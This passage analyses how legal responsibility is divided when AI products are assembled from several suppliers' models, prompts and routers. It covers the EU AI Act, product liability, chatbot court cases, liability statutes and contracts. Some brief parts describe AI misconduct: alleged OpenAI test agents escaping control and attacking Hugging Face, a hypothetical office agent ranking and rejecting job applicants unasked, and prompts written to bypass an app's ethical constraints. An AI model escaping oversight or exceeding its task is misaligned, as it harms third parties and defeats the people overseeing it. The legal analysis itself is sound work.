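A separate paragraph of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose components it uses to specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this covers suppliers of inputs as well as operators with a named role in the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplied items, so the software company now has a clearer basis for demanding an agreement with the model developer. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose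 models are exempt, so an open-weight model could require an agreement even if the open-source router in front of it would not.

Because this paragraph contains no opt-out, Schnurr finds it unclear whether a developer that has prohibited high-risk uses must still cooperate when someone builds its system into a high-risk product. The addition of models probably strengthens the case that it must, because a model developer is now expressly a supplier. Still, a small software company has little power to make a large developer sign an agreement. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would give the smaller company a text to start from.

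Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. It is also unclear how closely a developer must monitor what thousands of API customers build, and he doubts that a developer could monitor them all closely.

### Cases that test the rules

Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The views are his own. He argues against reading the rules so broadly that they would discourage routine updates. Those companies would presumably welcome that argument, but his cases are useful even to readers who reject it.

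Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool that puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template, sends the result through the API and returns a ranked list of candidates. The company clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chat system a new, high-risk purpose. This is true even though it has not changed the model and its technical work may amount to little more than a page of instructions.

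The answer is less clear if the company instead gives all its staff the general assistant. People in human resources still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. Nobody has built a recruiting tool, but the assistant may influence who gets an interview. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of such assistants into providers. Under a high threshold, however, an employer could get much the same help with ranking from improvised prompts that nobody has assessed.

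In another case, a retailer uses a high-risk system to screen job applications, and the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so there is little doubt that it answers for the system, but it may need a new conformity assessment. That depends on whether the vendor planned for the change in the original assessment, which gives vendors a reason to include a broad range of possible changes.

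A careful provider of a product with a router could assess every candidate model from the start and record which ones the router may use. A fallback to a model outside that list would then be much easier to recognise as an unforeseen change. A silent update by the model developer is harder to fit into this approach. The software company would have changed nothing and might not know about the update, yet the assessed system would no longer be the one in use. Schnurr raises the question of how changes to a model relate to the high-risk systems built on it but finds no rule that settles it. He also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

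Routing can also make it hard to tell testing from use. Providers often send a random selection of users to a new version to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a comparison inside a live product counts as development or as deployment of a modified system.

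His hospital case is closest to the mortgage error. Four high-risk systems from different vendors work in sequence:

| System | Task | Input from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | None |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | Risk score from A |
| C | Warns staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards | Risk class from A, which sets the alarm threshold |
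| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | Probability of deterioration from C |

A's vendor recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores that are distributed differently from the ones their vendors used to validate them, so C's warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed C.

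Each vendor remains the provider of its own system, but the rules do not settle who is responsible for the combination. The European Commission's draft would treat systems that jointly influence a decision as one system when classifying them, but all four are already high-risk, and classification does not identify a provider. The hospital is the closest to being an integrator because it connected the four through its own information system. One could argue that it put a new combined system into service, but Schnurr considers it an open question how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever orchestrates their products.

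The last case concerns an agent whose high-risk use nobody chose. A provider adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal software. Suppose an employee asks the agent to clear a backlog of email, and it ranks the job applications it finds there and replies to the weakest candidates. Article 25 refers to a party that modifies a system's purpose, but the employee did not ask for a ranking and the provider did not sell a recruiting tool. Schnurr therefore considers the article ill-suited to this case.

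The Commission's draft guidelines on classification fill part of this gap. If the agent's provider had marketed it for all kinds of office work without consistently excluding recruitment, recruitment would count as an intended use, and the provider would answer for a high-risk system. If the provider had clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the company that connected the agent would more likely answer for the system. But it is hard to say that the company changed the agent's purpose when it did not know what the agent was doing.

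The Commission plans guidance on these questions. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing the value chain guidelines. It does not appear to have published either set by early December.

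### Must the log contain the prompt and the served model?

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after launch, and let deployers monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other law, especially on data protection, can change that period. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

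Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not expressly require other high-risk systems, including the lending version, to record the prompt or which model was served.

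The purposes of Article 12 are still a good reason to record the served model. A provider can hardly identify a substantial modification if it does not know which model was running. CEN's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, supports this reading. Under the draft, traceability for Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its purpose. If a gateway had sent an applicant's case to an untested model, nobody could verify this from a log that recorded only the requested model. Recording the served model is also easy, since APIs such as Anthropic's already return it.

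The case for logging the full prompt is weaker. By the same reasoning, a provider would need the version of the template, because the template is part of the product it assessed, but not necessarily the finished text with the customer's details and the retrieved documents. The mortgage error was in the finished text, so a log could show an approved template and a tested model at every step, satisfy the draft's definition of traceability, and still omit the instruction to assume no charge. The better argument for keeping the finished text is that Article 12 also covers events that help to identify risks, and some risks are visible only in that text.

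CEN's draft leaves the provider to decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose and hazards. Two of its definitions could matter in practice:

- An event includes an expected change that does not occur. A provider could therefore treat a missing contract check as something to log, which would help with the steps that leave no trace in an ordinary log.
- Harm means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. A purely financial loss, like the customer's £280, would not usually count, so a provider might see little need for detailed logs of such cases.

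If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take far longer than six months.

Both retention articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the software company rented a ready-made agent service, the instructions to the sub-agent might exist only on the model developer's servers. The developer would not be the provider or deployer of the lending version, so neither article would require it to keep those instructions. The software company would have to secure access to them through the written agreement under Article 25.

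The logging standard is not yet final. CEN submitted its draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which was still a final draft in September. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law, but integrators designing their logs now can't rely on that presumption because no harmonised logging standard has been published.

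The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. An integrator that edits its templates every week and replaces its models every few months will have to decide which of those changes are significant.

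### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, does give one, and the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

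The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider how the product learns after launch and what effect other products may have on it if people can be expected to use them together. Both factors would matter in the hospital case.

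Suppose a patient there suffers brain damage because System C raised the alarm too late. She must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She can sue C's manufacturer and the manufacturer of any defective component that made C defective. A component can be software or a digital service, as long as the product's manufacturer supplied the connection or consented to it. The vendor designed C to use A's risk class, so A could well qualify as a component. A language model inside a product could also qualify, which would make its developer a possible defendant.

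A component maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product, or from instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. A model developer would probably invoke the first defence against an integrator with a bad template. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either without anything like the Shapley calculation, and the companies then have to settle their shares between themselves.

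Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is a log of several thousand entries.

The directive also eases the burden of proof through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

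| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely |

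The last row could help a claimant who cannot run a counterfactual replay, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model. The second row connects the directive to the AI Act. One of the directive's recitals gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. From December 2027, a high-risk system without the logging that Article 12 of the AI Act requires could therefore count as defective unless its maker proves otherwise.

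The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a claimant has much longer to sue. She normally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, within an overall limit of ten years from when the product reached the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have nothing left to disclose. This probably would not count as a failure to disclose, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. But the company would also have lost evidence it might need to rebut a presumption, which is a commercial reason to keep logs for longer.

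None of this would help the mortgage customer, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Its recitals also exclude information as such from the meaning of "product", so even a claimant with a physical injury might have to argue that a chatbot's bad advice was defective software rather than just wrong information. To recover her £280, the customer would have to rely on national contract law, negligence or the rules on financial services. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

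## How do courts and contracts elsewhere assign responsibility?

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a claim against a company whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information. The claim was much like the one the mortgage customer might bring. Two pending cases in California concern companies further up the supply chain, a software supplier and a model developer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

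In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. A link in the reply led to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

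In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

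Air Canada also weakened its case by not producing documents. It relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so this defence failed. It disputed the amount claimed but offered no evidence of the correct fare. Rivers drew an adverse inference, which means he assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. He awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

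The tribunal did not have to establish how the chatbot produced its answer. Air Canada gave it no information about the chatbot's nature, and Moffatt's screenshot was enough to prove the reply. The mortgage customer could probably prove the assistant's advice with a screenshot too, without any log. The bank would have a better argument than Air Canada on one point, because the correct information was in the customer's own contract, while Air Canada's was on another page of its website.

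No supplier took part in the case, so the tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from whoever built the chatbot. Other courts also do not have to follow the ruling, because it is a small-claims decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

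The main ruling on whether discrimination laws cover software suppliers is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Workday argued that the laws did not cover it because it only supplied software. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here means a person or company that acts for another, not an AI model. Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting.

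Judge Lin tested Workday's argument by imagining a supplier that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers do not know, so they are not liable for intentional discrimination, and if the supplier is not liable either, nobody is. The same problem would arise if the supplier hid the rule in a system prompt that employers could not read.

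Judge Lin ruled before any evidence was presented, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency. She allowed his claims of disparate impact to proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

In May 2025, the court let the age claims proceed as a preliminary collective action, which other rejected applicants can join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the court did this even though the employers may have used Workday's tools in different ways. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Judge Lin reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday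 can still argue, after the parties exchange evidence, that the applicants' situations differ too much. This could become a serious difficulty in cases about products with an orchestration layer, because applicants may not have faced the same system at all if each employer has its own template and a router picks the model.

Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In January 2026, it argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin rejected one of the argument's main supports. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that she refused to allow an immediate appeal on 6 July.

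A ruling in June 2026 may matter more to other suppliers. Workday had argued that its liability under California's employment law depended on whether its customers were liable, but the court held that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An integrator could therefore be liable even if the company using its product is not.

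No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings also leave open how far up the supply chain liability could reach. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to a company like Workday has a good argument that no employer delegated hiring to it. A supplier whose software only applied criteria written by the employer would have a stronger defence than Workday, because Mobley's case rests on the allegation that Workday's tools did more than that. Prompts make this distinction harder to draw, because an employer might write "prefer reliable candidates" and leave the model to determine what counts as reliable.

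### People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over events in which OpenAI both developed and operated the models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July, and that hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards for its experiments and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

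The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. It does not accept "rogue" AI as an explanation. The case is therefore about the company's decisions on testing and monitoring rather than the agents' choices.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

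The dispute is partly about records. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state also says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence) with mostly public information and redacted messages. An outside investigator may therefore depend on a court to see a developer's logs, even when the developer admits that incidents happened.

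No court has tested these allegations. Even if the state proves all of them, the case will not show how to divide responsibility when an integrator runs a developer's model in its own agent software, because OpenAI filled both roles.

### Does responsibility follow the system prompt?

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about auditing system prompts, describes a case in which a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison for engineering an AI companion app to produce prohibited content for profit. The court found that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the app. Lin and colleagues conclude that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt.

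Lin and colleagues' own account of the case doesn't support such a broad rule. The developers wrote the instructions, meant them to produce the prohibited content, ran the app and profited from it, so the court didn't have to choose between the prompt's writer and anyone else in a supply chain. It was also a criminal case about deliberate conduct, while most disputes over an orchestration layer will concern mistakes. Lin and colleagues cite an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, rather than the judgment. A safer reading is that someone who deliberately writes a prompt to produce illegal content can be criminally responsible for the result.

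They also use Moffatt's case as an example of missing protections in a prompt. The tribunal made no finding about a prompt, and the chatbot may not have had one. Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when many customer service chatbots still gave prewritten answers.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature adopted the provision in September 2025 as AB 316, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

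The law was a precaution, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cites Moffatt's case as an attempt and repeats a news report that Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". But in the decision, that phrase is Rivers's own summary of what the airline's argument amounted to.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Under the final text, defendants cannot blame the AI, but they can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity, including another company.

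The table applies this to the mortgage example, as if the customer had sued in California.

| Party | Does AB 316 apply? | An argument it could still make |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, it developed the models | The template lacked a contract check |
| Software company | Yes, it built the assistant | The bank supplied a misleading rate table |
| Bank | Yes, it used the assistant | It could not have foreseen the error |
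| Cloud platform | Unclear, as it only hosted the models | It had no control over the instructions |

Under AB 316, the software company could not defend itself by arguing that the lead agent decided on its own to assume there was no early repayment charge. It could still use the replay results to argue that a different table would have prevented the error. The law therefore makes good records more useful to a defendant, because the remaining defences depend on evidence about particular components.

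The bank's argument about foreseeability may be weaker than it looks. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that negligence generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A bank can foresee that an assistant will sometimes give wrong advice about charges, even if nobody could predict that a note under a table would cause it. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether companies that deploy agents, including those responsible for an agent that directs a group of others, should face strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). Their proposal for a registry tying every agent to a legally responsible person gives them a reason to emphasise gaps in existing law, but their point about foreseeability rests on established cases.

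Utah has a narrower rule. Under the *Utah Code*, a company accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The section does not list roles in a supply chain, so who it applies to depends on who each consumer law covers. In 2026, the Utah Legislature also passed *S.B. 256*, which applies a similar rule to libel and slander.

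None of these laws makes anyone liable automatically. A claimant still has to prove a breach of some other legal duty.

### What contracts move, and what they leave in place

Contracts between companies determine who ultimately bears a loss, but they usually cannot take away an outsider's claim. The mortgage customer never agreed to the terms between the software company and the model developer, so those terms would not limit what she could recover from the bank.

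Contracts usually assign responsibility through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs from certain claims. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic included an indemnity for claims that their services infringed someone's intellectual property. Both excluded claims to the extent that they arose from the customer's inputs or modifications, or from combining the service with technology the developer had not supplied. An orchestration layer does most of these things, since a system prompt is a customer input and a router that uses two developers' models combines each with technology from the other. The words "to the extent" make causation important again, because a developer might have to pay for one part of a loss but not another.

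A cloud platform can also make its indemnity depend on the prompt. When Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to the Azure OpenAI Service in late 2023, it required customers to take certain precautions, including a system prompt telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. An employee who shortened that prompt to save tokens could unknowingly have lost the company its protection.

These indemnities concerned intellectual property, so they would not cover bad mortgage advice. For other losses, both developers' terms limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the software company had paid the developer £20,000 in that period, and the same error cost 500 customers £280 each, or £140,000 in total. Even if the software company proved that the developer was entirely to blame, it would have to bear the remaining £120,000 or persuade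 the bank to share it.

Contracts can also be weak on notice of changes. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly available model. That gives an integrator time to run tests on known complaints, but a retirement notice does not cover a new safety classifier or a change to a router's rules. An integrator with enough bargaining power could also ask for notice of those changes, a record of which model served each call, and access to the developer's logs after a complaint. A small integrator will probably have to accept the standard terms. Since those terms change, it should at least keep a copy of the version in force on the date of each answer.

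### The Coalition for Secure AI's table of duties

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has drafted a Shared Responsibility Framework to give companies that negotiate such terms a list of duties to divide. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, an interactive guide to version 0.7, splits an AI product into five layers. It gives each layer one of three roles in each of nine areas of responsibility: primary (it is accountable), shared (it helps to do the work) or inherited (it is not directly involved, or relies on a layer above it).

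| Layer | What it covers | In the mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Permitted uses, acceptance of risk | The bank |
| Information | Data sources, including documents for retrieval | The bank, for the rate table |
| Application | Prompts, agents, tools, checks, human override | The software company |
| Platform | Running the models, separating customers, monitoring | The cloud platform |
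| Model provider | Training, the released model, its documentation | The model developer |

The layers stay the same when a different company supplies one of them. If the bank built its own assistant, it would take over the application layer and its duties. The framework is also more specific than the AI Act because it clearly places prompts in that layer.

Routing is harder to assign to one of the layers, and the guide's outline of them does not mention routers. A router that picks a template looks like part of the application, while one that switches models during an outage looks like part of the platform. Two companies could each assume that the other was responsible for recording the served model, unless their contract assigned the task.

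A voluntary table of duties binds nobody until the parties write it into a contract. A court might treat the table as evidence of what a careful company does, but would not have to. The table also cannot establish what caused a particular error. In the mortgage example, the misleading note belonged to the information layer, the missing check to the application layer and the careless reading to the model layer. The table would list three accountable owners without showing how much each contributed to the error.

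### Proving an output when the served model is unknown

A party that wants to use an AI output as evidence in a US federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the output is what the party claims it is. The evidence needed depends on what the party wants to prove. If the mortgage customer wanted to prove only that the assistant gave her certain advice, she could testify that her screenshot shows the answer she received. It would hardly matter which model produced the answer, as it did not matter in Moffatt's case.

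Which model ran matters much more when a party relies on an output's accuracy. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the result of a process or system by describing it and showing that it produces accurate results. Suppose the bank used Claude Fable 5 to sort 5,000 past conversations and wanted to prove that only 2% contained bad advice. If its log recorded only the requested model, Opus 4.8 might have done some of the sorting without the log showing it. Accuracy tests on Fable 5 alone would then cover only part of the process.

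The bank could fill the gap in two ways. It could identify the served models from other records, such as the API's list of attempts, if it had kept the responses. Or it could treat the whole arrangement, including the fallback, as the system and show how accurate that system was, for instance by having people check a random sample of the 5,000 results. The second method does not require the bank to know which model produced each result, but the sample must come from the original results, not from a new run. A counterfactual replay is also a machine's output, so a party relying on one would need evidence that it used the same model as the original.

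The threshold for authentication is low, and an opponent can still attack authenticated evidence as unreliable. A proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would raise the threshold for some machine-generated evidence. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony: sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods to the case. A party that could not identify the served model would have much more difficulty showing the last two. If adopted on the usual timetable, the rule would take effect no earlier than December 2027.

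## On what principle should responsibility be divided?

When several companies contribute to one wrong answer, current rules leave gaps and conflict over who should pay. Anyone who wants to fill a gap or criticise a rule needs a reason for holding one company responsible instead of another.

### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute to a government decision, so it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued for examining what each person did, rather than the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. According to Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their action or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

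The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) explain that the most visible cause of a computer error is often far from the decisions that led to it. In the mortgage example, the most visible cause is the lead agent's instruction to assume no early repayment charge. Before that, people had made decisions about the template, the routing rules and whether one agent could brief another without a check.

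An orchestration layer makes responsibility harder to divide, partly because some of the contributors are not people. A classifier chose the template, a router chose the model, and a model wrote the faulty instruction. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the gap arises when a machine acts in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, which makes it hard to hold the manufacturer responsible.

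Second, nobody may have approved the combination that failed. Twenty templates and five models make 100 possible pairings, before counting retrieved documents. Staff could carefully review every template and every model without ever reviewing the pairing a customer got.

Third, a model is the work of many people, whose contributions are no longer separate. Hopkins and colleagues compare the parts of an AI supply chain to the ingredients of a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks. An auditor with a good log can tell which sentences of a prompt came from the bank, but can't tell from any log which trainer's judgement made the small model careless about notes. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a flaw in the weights reaches every product built on the model at once, unless something downstream catches it.

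Thompson's tests still rule out some excuses. The developer might say that if it had not sold the software company a careless small model, a competitor would have. Thompson points out that every competitor could say the same, so accepting the excuse would leave nobody responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely, because it is much easier to name the person who let a template run without a contract check than the person responsible for "bad mortgage advice".

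### Two versions of the mortgage error

The main principles for dividing responsibility lead to different verdicts on two versions of the example. In the original version, the small model has always been careless about notes under tables, and as lead agent it writes the false assumption into the sub-agent's prompt.

In the update case, the small model used to detect that the note covered only new mortgages, and the assistant gave wrong advice 5% of the time. The developer then replaces the model without changing its name or telling anyone. The template and the rate table stay the same, but the error rate rises to 60%.

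| Principle | Original case | Update case |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever authorised the workflow | The bank | The bank |
| Whoever controls the layer | Mainly the software company | The developer |
| Whoever knew, or should have known | Split between all three | The developer |
| Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | Probably the software company | Probably the developer |
| Joint liability | Any company at fault owes the customer everything | The same |

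### The organisation that authorises the workflow

The bank decided to offer the assistant to its customers, so on this principle it is responsible for whatever the assistant tells them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* defends a version of this view for regulated firms, on the grounds that a firm governs the service in which an AI system acts on its behalf, even though it cannot control everything the system does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers company law as a precedent, because a firm is responsible as a single legal entity for decisions spread among its employees.

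The principle works well for instructions written by a model. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with employment, in which an employer bears the whole of an employee's share of liability. If a company could avoid that liability by giving the same job to an agent, the law would reward it for replacing staff. The Dutch tax authority similarly tried to avoid responsibility after its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output becomes responsible for it.

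It is less clear who authorised what. The bank approved the service, but the software company allowed the lead agent to brief sub-agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) centres responsibility on the coordinating software, which it treats as representing its designer's intentions. On that reading, the software company would answer for the original case.

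Assigning responsibility according to who gave authorisation can also place it on the wrong person. Suppose a bank employee clicks "approve" on each answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a person in this position is exposed to liability while the designer of the retrieval system that caused the error is not. The principle is more defensible if it applies to the organisation that launched the service rather than the last employee in the process.

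In the update case, the verdict looks unfair to the bank, which approved an assistant that worked. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* itself objects that current rules make firms liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. One reply is that liability gives customers a reason to demand information from their suppliers. UK financial rules already require firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, and suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. A large bank could probably get such terms from a software company, but a small software company has little leverage over a major developer.

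*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would therefore keep the regulated firm as the main responsible party but hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells models and cloud services, helped fund the research. Keeping customers primarily responsible would suit Microsoft, though regulating suppliers would not. The proposal does not rank its four factors, even though they can point to different companies.

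### Control over each layer

Under the control principle, each company is responsible for the part of the system it can change, roughly as in the Coalition for Secure AI's table of duties. This seems fair because no company is held responsible for another's work, and it gives each company a reason to maintain its own part.

It also gives the clearest answer in the update case, because only the developer changed anything and the others could not have restored the old model.

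The original case is harder, because no layer was faulty enough to explain the error alone. In the invented replay, the error was common only when the small model used the template without a contract check. If each company answers only for its own layer, each can say that its part worked acceptably with a better partner. But a company also controls which parts it combines. The software company wrote the rule that paired the small model with that template, so it has most of the responsibility here.

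When a model writes an instruction, the software company can also try to evade responsibility by saying that it did not control the agent's wording. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depends mainly on culpability, companies may point to an agent's autonomy to absolve themselves. A company could then reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Responsibility therefore has to depend on what the company could have controlled. The software company could have blocked unsupported assumptions in briefs to sub-agents, or had a program compare those briefs with the customer's contract, without predicting the exact sentence.

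Any scheme that divides responsibility by the main companies' layers may leave out some contributors. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point to the makers of third-party tools that agents use. Under the EU's AI Act, these makers are often neither model providers nor system providers, so their duties depend mostly on contracts. If the false statement about charges had come from an outside mortgage calculator, the calculator's maker would have controlled the most important claim in the answer.

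### Knowledge of the risk

A company that knows about a danger has more reason to act than one that does not. But knowledge of an AI product is usually split among several companies. In the original case, each fact looks minor until someone combines it with the others. The developer may know from its tests that the small model overlooks notes under tables. The software company knows that the assistant reads rate tables, and the bank knows that many existing customers would pay a charge.

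A rule based on actual knowledge would reward companies for not monitoring their systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this incentive in current regulation. Close monitoring creates evidence against a firm that could plausibly have claimed ignorance if it had monitored little. Thompson removes most of this incentive by accepting ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. His standard, like negligence law, does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular mistake.

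Developers can reasonably worry about this standard, because thousands of companies may build on one model and its developer cannot see all their products. An update that improves most of those products may harm a few, and the developer may never have heard of the mortgage assistant. This lack of knowledge is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for the missing contract check, which it could not have known about, but it is a weaker defence in the update case. The developer knew it was replacing a model that others relied on. Without knowing anything about mortgages, it could have announced the change, described the test results that got worse and kept the old version available for a time.

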